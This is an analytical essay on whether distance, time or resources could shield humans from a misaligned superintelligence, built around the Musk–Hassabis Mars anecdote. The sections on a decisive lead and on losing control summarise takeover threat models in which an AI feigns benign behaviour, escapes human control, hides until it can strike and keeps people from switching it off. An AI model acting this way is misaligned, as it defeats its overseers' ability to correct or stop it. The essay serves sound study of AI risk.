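# Can a Head Start Protect Humans from a Superintelligence?

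## The claim and what it assumes

Some people hope that a head start would keep all or part of humanity safe from a hostile artificial intelligence. The head start might be a settlement on another planet, a few years' lead, or human ownership of the factories, armies and power stations when the conflict begins. The usual answer is that an AI far more capable than people would soon cancel any such advantage, and people would lose control wherever they lived. The best-known statement of this argument comes from a 2012 conversation between Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. When Musk explained why he wanted to settle Mars, Hassabis warned him about superintelligent machines and, in the most familiar version of the story, added that they could follow humans there.

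### The 2012 exchange

Several versions of the story exist, and they disagree. The one closest to the participants is *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023). He quotes Hassabis directly as saying that the two met at a conference and got on at once, and that Hassabis then went to see Musk's rocket factory. The rest is Isaacson's paraphrase. In the canteen above the assembly lines, Musk said that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, since machines could surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor what the company was doing. Nobody in this version mentions an AI coming to Mars, and the threat of AI is, if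 anything, another reason to go there.

The line about following comes from a history of OpenAI that the New York Times published later in 2023. In this version, as Gizmodo quotes it, Musk presented Mars as an escape from overpopulation and other dangers, and Hassabis agreed that the plan was sound "so long as super-intelligent machines didn't follow" and wipe people out there as well. As in the other account, Musk was speechless and invested.

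Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, told the story again in June 2025, in an interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. The blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) quotes the interview at length. In Thiel's account, Hassabis says that he is working on the most important project in the world, building a superhuman AI. Musk replies that his own project is the most important, because he is making humans an interplanetary species. Hassabis answers, "Well, you know my A.I. will be able to follow you to Mars." This version drops the condition and the destruction, leaving an unqualified statement about what one company's product could do.

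Thiel himself calls this "the rough conversation", so it may not be exact. He was well placed to hear about it because, according to Firstpost, he organised the conference where the two men met and had invested in both their companies. None of these accounts places him in the factory. He also adds a claim missing from the 2023 versions, that Musk took until 2024 to absorb the point. His evidence, quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn't Understand His Own Robot Revolution*, is a dinner that year at which Thiel talked of leaving the country if Donald Trump lost the election and Musk said there was nowhere to go. Two hours later, Thiel concluded that Musk no longer believed in Mars as a political project. The date is therefore Thiel's inference from one remark at dinner. UnHerd (2025) then reported that the talk with Hassabis had inspired Musk's change of heart twelve years later.

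Some evidence suggests that the warning sank in slowly. When Isaacson visited Musk in the spring of 2023, Musk was still wondering how long people had to build a colony on Mars before an AI apocalypse destroyed civilisation on Earth, and he called getting there "far more pressing" than before. He probably would not have said that if he had taken the Times version of the objection to heart. The claim that he later gave up on Mars is weaker, since he was still arguing for settlement in 2026, as Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* records.

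As news outlets summarised one another, the wording changed in a way that altered the argument. Business Insider, summarising the Times, reported Hassabis as saying that the plan would work if AI did not make the trip. Fox News, summarising Business Insider, reported that he warned about AI "accompanying" the colonists. The threat had changed from an AI that pursues people across the solar system to one they bring with them. This is probably a misreading of Hassabis, but the worry is reasonable, because settlers who depend on AI-run machines would take the problem with them. The same Fox article describes a study in which an AI-run robot chemist worked out how to make oxygen-producing catalysts from Martian ores.

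A fuller first-hand account is most likely to come from Hassabis's side. Sebastian Mallaby based his 2026 biography, *The Infinity Machine*, partly on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. When Musk gave his own history in April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he focused on a different conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI essentially came out of a discussion with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who had called him a "specieist" for putting the survival of humanity above that of AI. Although the exact words Hassabis and Musk exchanged are unknown, the accounts agree that Hassabis warned Musk about AI and that Musk fell silent. The 2023 accounts add that Musk invested afterwards.

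### The argument, step by step

The argument needs more premises than any version of the canteen anecdote includes, but it does not depend on who said what there. Two terms need to be defined first.

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, including strategy, science and persuasion. A very good chess program does not qualify, because it is only good at chess. No AI system of late 2026 qualifies. But in May 2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that the field was in the "foothills of the singularity" and that this left "little margin for error" over the next decade (The Stanford Daily, *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"*, 2026). The singularity is the point at which AI advances on its own faster than people can control. Hassabis expected the next era to bring agents that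 put together plans and act in the world, and early ones were already in use by that autumn.

An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what humans want, even if it has no malice. Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing out its goals, so it may learn goals they did not intend. For example, a system rewarded for shortening a hospital's waiting lists might do so by turning patients away. The hospital could remove a human manager who did the same, but the fear is of a system that nobody could remove.

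With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI is far more capable than the people who oppose it. The difference between what each side can achieve with the same resources and time is the capability gap.
2. The AI is misaligned.
3. It has a reason to displace, restrict or kill people wherever they are, including distant ones. This is the motive premise.
4. It can act, physically or electronically, wherever people live. This is the reach premise.
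5. Any advantage that humans hold at the outset is small compared with the capability gap.
6. So humans lose control wherever they live.

Thiel's version of the remark contains little beyond the reach premise. The Times version adds a hint of motive, since the machines "destroy humanity" once they arrive. Isaacson's version includes the capability gap and the possible wish to be rid of people, but no journey. The claim depends heavily on the fifth premise, yet nobody in any of the versions argues for it. A listener who hears "the AI could follow you" can easily add "and of course it would win" without noticing.

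Different objections apply to different premises. Mallaby, who is sceptical of superintelligence as a goal, has pointed to the friction involved in getting a model into use in an army, a government or a company. In a 2026 discussion hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argued that having the best model on a laboratory's server does not settle a contest. On this view, however intelligent an AI is, its intelligence does not quickly turn into power. The objection therefore counts mainly against the fifth premise, because a modest head start lasts longer if that conversion is slow.

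Musk's own answer addresses misalignment. In court he compared AI to a very smart child, whom parents cannot control once it grows up but can raise to be honest and good. He was more specific in 2023, when he told Isaacson that his new company, xAI, would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", which would probably want to keep humanity because humans are an interesting part of the universe. Both proposals assume the full capability gap. They work only if someone can instil the right values, and a head start helps only by giving people time to do so.

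Other critics accept that the AI's goals would conflict with human ones but deny that it would bother with Mars. Two parties can want different things and still have no reason to fight, especially when they are a hundred million miles apart. The standard reply is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Those who doubt the reach premise argue that something still has to cross the distance and work on arrival, however clever the AI is.

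Another objection is that people may have a capable AI on their side. If they do, the relevant capability gap is between the two AIs, and it may be small. Isaacson writes that when Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI over dinner in 2015, they decided that many competing AI systems, checking one another, would be safer than a few under corporate control. The objection assumes that the AI on the human side is not misaligned too.

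Page's position is odder. According to Isaacson, he asked Musk why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Page disputes none of the premises and accepts the conclusion, but denies that it is bad news.

The conclusion follows only if every premise holds, which makes the argument more fragile than it sounds in an anecdote. Someone who gave each of the five premises an independent 80 per cent chance would give all of them together about 33 per cent. But the premises are not independent. A wider capability gap makes it more likely both that the AI can reach Mars and that a given head start is too small, so anyone who is sure of a very large gap can be fairly sure of those two premises as well. A large gap supports the premise about motive much less, because an AI's ability to do more of what it wants is little evidence of what it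 wants.

### Time, distance and resources

A head start is any advantage that humans hold at the outset, and the word covers three rather different things.

A head start in time is a period in which people can prepare before a misaligned superintelligence exists or acts. Musk appealed to this kind of head start in 2023 when he talked of building a colony before an AI apocalypse. Hassabis did too when he called at Stanford for more international coordination on AI regulation within five to ten years, though he would use the time for prevention and Musk would use it to build rockets. This kind of head start helps only if people use the time before it runs out.

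Distance works differently because it does not run out, though faster travel reduces its value. The standard example is again Musk's plan to settle Mars. Nolan reports in *DeepMind's boss joins Bill Gates, Werner Herzog, and many others* that Musk aims to have a million people there by 2050. Nobody lives there yet, so people would need time to gain the advantage of distance. Until the settlement could feed and repair itself, a superintelligence could stop the supply ships without going to Mars.

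Humans already have a head start in resources. They own practically all the factories, mines, weapons and power stations, along with the computers on which any AI would run. Musk argued in Patel's interview *Elon Musk* (2026) that the output of AI chips was growing almost exponentially while electrical output outside China was roughly flat, so the supply of power would limit how many chips anyone could switch on. An AI that wanted to grow would at first have to buy that power from people, persuade them to provide it, or steal it. Unlike distance, this advantage can change hands, and its owners may give it away for ordinary commercial reasons. Musk proposes to solve the shortage by putting data centres in orbit, where he expects solar panels to be about five times as effective as on the ground.

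### Losing control and dying

In the Times version, the settlers face destruction, but the argument's conclusion is about loss of control. Humans have lost control when they can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems, which can happen even if humans survive.

Suppose that a million people live on Mars in a settlement that could survive indefinitely without supplies from Earth. A misaligned superintelligence takes over the Earth and leaves them alone. The settlers are all alive and run their own water plants and courts, but they have still lost control, because they cannot correct, stop or overrule the superintelligence. This is true even if the AI never leaves Earth and has no interest in them. The motive and reach premises determine what happens afterwards, including whether the AI lets the settlement grow, mine the asteroids or build a superintelligence of its own. If the AI allows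 none of these, the settlers have survived but have no say over their future.

So even a very good argument that some people would survive a takeover does not refute the conclusion. If Musk's truth-seeking AI keeps humans because it finds them interesting, they survive on its terms and for as long as it stays interested. When he compares AI to a smart child, he is openly betting that people can give up control and be all right, provided the AI has absorbed the values it was taught. That might be a good outcome. Losing control to an AI that wanted what people want would be strange and perhaps humiliating, but it need not be a catastrophe, because the catastrophe comes from the premise that the AI is misaligned.

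Thiel seems to have had control in mind all along. In 2024, he imagined "the socialist U.S. government, the woke A.I." following the settlers to Mars. He didn't expect either to kill anyone. He was complaining that people could no longer escape them by moving to Mars.

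## The case that no modest head start is enough

Anyone who repeats the Mars story assumes that human advantages would be small compared with the capability gap. Several writers have tried to show why. They disagree about how clever the AI would have to be and whether it would have to fight, but they agree that a head start is a fixed advantage, while greater capability keeps producing new ones.

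### A decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one of its chapters, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would matter most to an AI trying to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it is substantially better at the task than the rest of civilisation combined, so hacking better than any one person isn't enough.

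These abilities threaten every kind of head start. An AI could get resources from people through hacking, trading and manipulation, and its research could produce weapons, or space transport that would make distance matter less. It wouldn't need all of these abilities at the beginning, because an AI that was very good at AI research could use that skill to make itself persuasive.

Bostrom imagines the takeover in stages. Researchers build a "seed AI" that gets better at improving itself until it does most of that work, and its intelligence then rises very quickly. It draws up a long-term plan and pretends to be nice, escaping human control if it has to. It acts openly only at the end, perhaps by killing people at once to remove the opposition. While it pretends, humans still have all their factories and armies, but they don't know there is anything to use them against, so a lead of a few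 years helps them very little.

The plan succeeds if it gives the AI what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Once an AI has that lead, no human head start on Earth matters, more or less by definition. The dispute is about whether an AI could gain that lead before people stopped it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, thinks a superintelligence could quickly overcome a modest human head start. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that it could at least match a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. MIRI expects that it would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike, and that it could prepare many attempts at once, only one of which would need to work.

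Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, state their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Much of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that trained it and relies on human help until it no longer needs people. They offer the story as an illustration rather than a forecast, because they think anyone can predict who would win, even if they can't predict how.

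Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that nobody can foresee what a trained AI will want. Evolution shaped humans to seek out rich food, and supermarkets ended up selling ice cream, which nobody could have predicted from the original evolutionary pressure. The forum essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* rejects this argument, saying that evolution selected for survival and humans still very much want to survive. But it agrees that people would lose control. The two sides disagree about why the AI would be misaligned, and a person could hold either view and still think a head start is useless.

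### How clever the AI would have to be

AIs may not need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who was then directing AI strategy at the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs with roughly human skills would threaten civilisation if they wanted to disempower people and were about as numerous as people, or more so. He means an actual defeat rather than subtle manipulation.

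The AIs would become so numerous by being copied. Raising and educating another million engineers takes a country more than twenty years. A company can add a million copies of a trained AI as soon as it has the computers to run them, and every copy starts out knowing everything the original learned.

The company would already own some of those computers, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. AI models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as writing one. The machines that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore write about 45 trillion in the same time. If a human-level worker gets through ten tokens a second for a working year of 2,000 hours, that is 72 million tokens a year, so 45 trillion tokens are about 625,000 years of work. If the training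 took three months, the same machines could do the work of roughly 2.5 million people. The number would be somewhat lower in practice, because hardware usually runs less efficiently when a model is writing than when it is learning.

This is an enormous workforce for one company but a tiny fraction of humanity. On these assumptions, matching the human population would take more than three thousand times as much computing power. Someone would have to build and power all of it, so in Karnofsky's version a head start in resources helps as long as people decide who gets the computers. His argument also depends on the copies being on the same side, and being copies doesn't guarantee that.

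*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI would soon leave humans powerless if it made decisions slightly but consistently better than any combination of them, even without great numbers. Its example is the team video game Dota 2. If every 1,500 rating points triples the odds of winning, the best players, who are about 12,000 points above an ordinary one, should win at odds of 6,561 to 1.

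But 12,000 points is a huge gap, so the calculation does little to support the word "slightly". The claim holds up better over a long run of games. On the same scale, a player who is only 150 points ahead wins about 53 per cent of games, but has about a 96 per cent chance of winning the majority of 1,001 games. A slight edge is therefore enough in a long conflict made up of many small contests, but not if the other side begins far ahead or can end the conflict early. A head start is supposed to give humans one of these advantages.

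### Speed of thought and research

MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, although today's hardware uses far more energy than a brain for comparable work. An AI that thought ten thousand times faster than people would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. It would make up a five-year human lead in research in about four and a half hours. MIRI expects the AI to win a war because it would have better technology, as a modern army would against an eleventh-century one.

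MIRI accepts that research involves more than thinking. Faster thinking therefore doesn't speed up a whole project by the same factor. Suppose a project takes people ten years, nine spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten thousand times faster would do the nine years of thinking in about eight hours, but the experiments would still take a year. The project would go about ten times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would barely improve on that. To finish a hundred times faster than people, the AI would have to cut the time for experiments to about five weeks.

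MIRI answers that clever people already find ways to manage with few physical tests. Designers of space probes can't test many versions of a probe, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations. A very fast mind would find every experiment slow, and it would have time to take that much care over everything. It would probably also favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which can run experiments and build things far more quickly than human-scale machines.

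This reply is good where people already understand the physics well enough to simulate it. In other areas somebody still has to run the experiment, and nobody knows how often a superintelligence could avoid doing so. The two hundred years a week are therefore years of thought, and MIRI makes a much stronger claim by calling them years of scientific progress.

### Options that people would not foresee

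People can prepare only for threats they have thought of. This is hard to illustrate because nobody can give an example of a threat that humans could never have imagined. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer avoids this problem by imagining humans whose purpose is to serve ants.

In one of his stories, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, imagines humans who greatly enjoy spearing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms and drop them beside ant colonies, where they spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. Conitzer thinks people might be in the same position with a superintelligence and never be able to know "what hit us".

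He was writing about how to instruct an AI that does what people ask, and he admits that the analogy fails in places. For example, ants did not create humans. But the point about foresight applies at least as well to a conflict, because the humans in the story do harm only by accident, whereas a hostile AI would look for whatever its opponents had overlooked.

The argument is awkward because it works equally well against any defence. If someone explains why a settlement on Mars would be hard to attack, the reply is always that the AI would think of something. Perhaps it would, but humans can't do just anything to ants, and even a very clever AI could not build a spacecraft that outran light. The possibility of unforeseen options is a good reason to trust any particular defence less, but it provides no basis for estimating how much less.

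### How growth uses up a lead

Compounding growth, more than anything else, makes a large head start look small. MIRI lists underestimating it among the common mistakes people make about AI, because machines that build copies of themselves can go from "undetectable" to "ubiquitous" in surprisingly few doublings.

Let humans hold resources H and the AI hold A, and let the two amounts grow continuously at rates h and a. The AI draws level at the time t when A·e^(at) equals H·e^(ht), which gives

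t = ln(H/A) / (a − h)

Suppose that people start with a million times as much as the AI. The world produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so on that measure the AI starts out equivalent to a business that produces about $100 million a year. If human resources double every 20 years, their growth rate h is about 0.035 a year. An AI whose resources double every year has a growth rate of about 0.69 and catches up after about 21 years. An AI whose resources double every three months has a growth rate of about 2.77 and catches up after about 5 years.

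| Human lead at the outset | AI doubles every 3 months | AI doubles every year | AI doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 2.5 years | 10 years | 66 years |
| A millionfold | 5 years | 21 years | 133 years |
| A billionfold | 8 years | 31 years | 199 years |

Making the lead a thousand times larger delays an AI that doubles yearly by only about ten more years. The time it takes to catch up depends on the logarithm of the lead but directly on the growth rates, so the growth rates matter far more. In that sense, even a billionfold lead is modest if the AI grows fast enough. Slower growth helps humans. If the AI doubles every five years, a millionfold lead lasts for more than a century, and if it grows no faster than its opponents, it never catches up. Start-ups sometimes double in a year and some bacteria do it in under an hour, but whole economies usually take a decade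 or more, and nobody has yet seen how fast an economy of machines would grow.

Above all, the calculation leaves out what humans might do in the meantime. Destroying half of the AI's resources would set it back by only one doubling, about a year in the slower case and three months in the faster one. Destroying 99 per cent would gain people about seven years in the slower case and less than two in the faster one. People would therefore have to destroy almost all of its resources at once or attack repeatedly. Slowing the AI's growth would work much better. People could refuse to sell it chips and electricity. If they held it to their own growth rate, they would keep their whole lead. They could also use AI systems of their own to grow faster.

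They would do none of this if they didn't know they were in a race, and the calculation supports Bostrom's emphasis on secrecy. Halfway through the 21 years, the AI still holds only a thousandth as much as people do, so it might look like just another successful company.

The formula is crude in other ways, and they don't all favour the same side. No growth rate lasts for ever, since mines and power stations take time to build and run into physical limits. But an AI that steals a data centre also takes those resources from humans, which closes the gap faster than growth alone. Drawing level in resources is also not the same as winning, since a single AI might defeat a divided humanity with a tenth of its resources, or fail to win with ten times as much.

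### Losing control without a fight

Humans might also give up their head start voluntarily. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* begins with cars, which people may soon rarely drive because machines will do it better. If AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions in general, people will probably hand over most of the decisions where competence matters. The systems could also manipulate the situation to gain control of decisions that nobody meant to give them. Once AI makes most decisions, humans have lost control of the future, and the argument concludes that the future will be bad by human standards. Being cheaper or faster than people might be enough for this to happen, even if the systems aren't wiser.

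A head start in resources doesn't protect people who put an AI in charge of those resources. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and needs to hire an adult to run it for him. He starts with all the money and every legal right, but he can't tell which of the many applicants have his interests at heart and which are just good at interviews.

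AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, which is that people already use software that is far better than they are at its task, and it hasn't disempowered them. A route planner has more information about the roads than any driver, but the driver still chooses where to go. This is a fair description of software so far, but it is weaker evidence about a system that could also advise people on where to go, and usually be right.

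The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, says that humans would lose control in any case. In his paper *Control Inversion* (2025), he writes that people have meaningful control of an AI only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He regards control as a contest in which humans would face a faster, more strategic opponent and would lose whatever constraints they had imposed at the start. Those constraints are a form of head start. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes the paper as a warning that AI systems will absorb power from people rather than grant it to them.

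Aguirre's standard is perhaps too demanding. Hardly any shareholders could explain how their company works, but they can sack the board. If people could always override an AI and switch it off, most would say they were in control even if they didn't understand it. But they might become unwilling to use the switch, or the AI might prevent them from using it. A company that depends on an AI for all its decisions may find switching it off almost as bad as closing down.

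### Chimpanzees

Musk makes a simpler argument. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him whether people would still be in control in ten years, and he thought it unlikely. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, he said that if the gap in intelligence between AI and humans is much larger than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees in control. He added that it would be vanity to think he could control such an AI himself.

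Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their size, and their ancestors lived in African forests long before *Homo sapiens* existed. Neither advantage gives them any control over what happens to those forests now. The comparison is useful because it is a real case in which greater intelligence made a long head start worthless, and there are few real cases to draw on.

We can learn much less from human dominance over other animals about how large the gap in intelligence has to be, or how long it takes to gain control. Bostrom also starts from the fact that a slight expansion of mental abilities put humans in charge of other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no such power. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. A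 commenter in the same discussion adds that human power has grown enormously over the last 20,000 years without a comparable change in intelligence, because people accumulated knowledge and passed it on. Another replies that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. Both commenters are right, and together their points suggest that intelligence gave humans an early advantage but took a very long time to give them anything close to complete control. An AI might not need that long, because it could learn most of what people know from the start.

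Humans also have chances that chimpanzees never had. People are building AI and, at least for a while, will be able to test it and cut off its electricity. Chimpanzees did not build humans and had no similar control over them, so we can't infer from the comparison whether people will use these chances.

It also doesn't settle what happens to the losers. In an older interview with Axios, Musk said that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into very small habitats. He was more reassuring when he spoke to Isaacson in August 2026. HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類* reports him as saying that people don't usually go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, so an AI may have little interest in controlling people. But although hardly anyone wishes chimpanzees harm, they have lost much of their land to people who wanted it for something else.

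### Settlements founded centuries earlier

According to an argument that appeared in an online forum, a misaligned superintelligence could overtake humans who had a lead of several centuries, however far they had got. Suppose cheap spaceflight arrives this century and superintelligence doesn't, so that people have spread far beyond Mars by the time somebody builds a misaligned one. The AI's ships would carry no human bodies, so they could withstand higher accelerations and reach higher speeds. Its machines could also reproduce more quickly at each stop before sending out the next wave, whereas human settlers would need decades to raise a generation.

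The same growth calculation applies to territory as to money. The settlers' early start sets their initial lead, but how long they keep it depends on how fast each side expands. The argument holds only if ships can make the journey and an AI wants to send them. In that case, an extra century of settlement delays the settlers' meeting with the AI but doesn't prevent it.

The same forum argument also concludes that settling space could make a catastrophe more likely. More settlements would probably mean more people, including more who might build a dangerous AI. One reply was that the risk depends on how many people work on AI, not on how many places they live in. It is doubtful that Mars would add much to the human population any time soon, but distance would cause trouble even if the population stayed the same. Governments on Earth that agreed to slow down AI research could not easily enforce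 the agreement on another planet, and settlers who feared that Earth would break it might decide to build their own superintelligence first.

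## The case that distance gives some protection

Musk thinks a settlement on Mars would make people safer even from dangers that begin on Earth, including AI. In a July 2026 post on X, translated by the Russian site iXBT in *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии, защита от цифрового вируса*, he said the journey of about six months would automatically quarantine Mars from a deadly pandemic. He also said that because Mars is roughly 4 to 20 light-minutes away, people might be able to stop a computer virus or an AI attack even if it travelled at the speed of light. He added that this would reduce the risk but not remove it, and that he mostly wants to go because he finds exploration inspiring.

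The claim that distance gives some protection is much easier to defend than the claim that Mars would be safe. The six-month trip to Mars would act as a good quarantine against disease, because infected travellers would nearly always fall ill before they landed. It would work less well against malicious software, because a compromised computer could run normally for the whole trip and arrive undetected.

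The delay doesn't give the settlers extra warning, because a warning from Earth travels no faster than the attack. If people on Earth take an hour to notice the attack, the warning arrives an hour after it. The delay does stop an AI on Earth from steering an attack moment by moment, though the AI could send a program that works alone. The settlers' main advantage is that almost everything from Earth would reach them through a few antennas and landing sites. They could inspect whatever came in or shut the antennas off, which no city on Earth could easily do. But they would have to do it before they were sure anything was wrong, and be able to live without Earth afterwards.

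### A library on the Moon

Musk added a second proposal on 1 December 2026, in the first episode of God Coded, a series from the American magazine Tablet. El Cronista's *Elon Musk quiere construir una “biblioteca” fuera de la Tierra* reports that he told the host, Liel Leibovitz, that people should preserve all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. According to Entrevue, he was worried about a natural disaster, a nuclear war or a rogue superintelligence that destroyed everyone or almost everyone. He cited the fall of Rome, after which Europeans forgot how to build aqueducts and spent centuries catching up.

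The library would be text laser-engraved on stone or an equally durable material, so people could read it without electricity. Infobae's *Elon Musk propone guardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) notes that the plan has no launch date, budget or SpaceX mission. Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026) reports Musk as saying that if humanity misses its present chance to settle other planets, it may have to wait several thousand years for another.

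A library helps people who have survived but lost knowledge. Survivors without basic engineering would struggle to fetch a book from the Moon, so a copy inside a mountain on Earth would serve them better. Settlers already on the Moon could read the lunar copy. But lost knowledge isn't the main danger in a conflict with an AI. If the AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to use the library, and if it ruled the survivors, it would presumably have read the library too.

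The library might matter in one case, if an AI defeated humanity and then broke down, perhaps because it had taken over the chip factories before it knew how to keep them running. Anyone left alive would face much the same task as the survivors of a nuclear war, and could use the library's instructions. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the interview, Musk predicts that machine intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, so that even trillions of people could not compete with it. He is less sure that it will be robust, so he wants people, who cope well with conditions on Earth, to remain as a backstop.

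### Separate planets

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, gives a more general reason for spreading out. A "great filter" is a barrier that prevents almost all life from becoming a civilisation that astronomers could detect. Garrett suggests that AI is this barrier, because civilisations build a superintelligence that destroys them before they have properly settled a second planet. He thinks civilisations might therefore send out radio signals for only 100 or 200 years.

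He checks the idea with the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out signals at any one time. Simplified, it is

N = (suitable planets formed per year) × (fraction that produce a technical civilisation) × L

where L is the number of years for which such a civilisation lasts. Garrett takes about 0.1 for the first term and an optimistic 0.1 for the second, so N is about 0.01 × L. If L is 100 to 200 years, there are only one or two such civilisations in the galaxy, and it is no surprise that astronomers haven't found another. But as Garrett says, biologists prefer values for the second term that are many orders of magnitude smaller. The galaxy would then be silent whatever AI did, so the silence is weak evidence that AI is to blame.

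Garrett's case for settling other planets doesn't depend on aliens. A single disaster could wipe out a species that lives on only one planet. If people lived on several planets and an AI destroyed those on one of them, the rest might survive and learn from the mistake. He also suggests using distant settlements to study advanced AI without endangering everyone at once.

Distance is a much better defence against an AI that destroys itself along with its makers than against one that survives and can travel through space. Garrett worries that armies will hand decisions to AI systems that escalate a conflict into nuclear war, and that a superintelligence might release an engineered virus. Settlers on Mars would be well out of the way of both, but in the case of the virus, they would still share the solar system with the AI that made it. Garrett says that a civilisation of machines would be especially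 well suited to exploring space and could spread across the galaxy. But his explanation of the silence works best if the machines perish too, because if AIs usually outlived their makers, astronomers might expect to see some of them.

The test beds have a similar problem. An experiment on Mars is isolated only if the AI can't get off Mars, and nobody could be confident of that before running the experiment.

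### What refuges are good for

A refuge is a place built or chosen so that some people survive a catastrophe that kills most others. Researchers have studied refuges mainly with wars, plagues and asteroids in mind. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015), Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra examined sites underground, underwater and in space, and what occupants would need to survive and rebuild. Nick Beckstead was more doubtful in *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), because a purpose-built refuge makes the difference only if the disaster is bad enough to kill nearly everyone outside and mild enough to spare the people inside. Some people also already live in very remote places or serve on submarines, so humanity has a few refuges without building new ones.

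Alexey Turchin and Brian Green argue in *Islands as Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* that the world has so many islands, with such varied conditions, that at least one might escape a given disaster. Islands are good places to avoid an epidemic, though a tsunami or a disease carried by birds could still reach them.

A plague is more likely to miss at least one island when there are many of them. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching each of twenty islands, independently of the others. Each island then has only a 10 per cent chance of escaping, but the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent.

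An opponent that searches for survivors changes the result, even if it is no better than the plague at reaching any one island, because it can search again. Its first search, like the plague, has an 88 per cent chance of missing at least one island. After two searches, each island has a 1 per cent chance of having escaped both. The chance that any survive falls to 18 per cent after the second search and 2 per cent after the third. A plague can die out when it runs out of people to infect, but an opponent can notice that an island has gone quiet and send someone to check.

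The calculation underestimates the survivors' chances by ignoring that they could use the time between searches to move or hide better. But it also overestimates them by ignoring that refuges often have the same weakness. Twenty bunkers with the same model of air filter, for example, might all fail to the same attack. Toby Ord similarly argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that spreading to other planets helps with disasters that strike each planet separately, but much less with those that would strike them all. A misaligned AI is the obvious example of a danger that might not stay on one planet.

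### Better than a warm scarf

People in AI safety have mostly dismissed space settlement as a direct defence, but a few think it could help in other ways. On Arbital, a website for explaining and debating ideas, users once estimated the probability of a claim that compared off-Earth colonies to a warm scarf as protection against AI. Eric Bruylant's answer differed from everyone else's by about 80 percentage points.

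He agreed with the others that being away from Earth would provide "essentially no protection" once a hostile AI existed, but he hoped that a colony would make a hostile AI less likely to arise. He thought that technical progress and the ability to coordinate both depend on a high concentration of excellent people with sensible incentives. A colony could select its members, perhaps by charging them half a million dollars for the trip, and design its institutions from scratch. If it had enough time to become established, it might well build the first AI that could repeatedly improve itself, and he expected its people to coordinate on safety better than teams on Earth.

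Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented on the same claim as Bruylant, also denied that a colony would reduce the risk directly. He compared a colony to better governance or public debate. He expected off-Earth colonies to improve institutions in the long run, as he thought European colonisation of North America had.

The price of a ticket would select people for wealth and tolerance of danger rather than wisdom, and such people could build a dangerous AI. Christiano's argument is better because it doesn't need the settlers to be exceptional. New societies can try rules that older ones can't agree on, and others can copy those that work. But the American example took centuries, and it was a disaster for the people who already lived there. Neither man treated his argument as a reason to pay for rockets. Bruylant was about 96 per cent sure that there were much better ways to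 reduce the risk from AI, and about 77 per cent sure that no colony would be established well enough in time.

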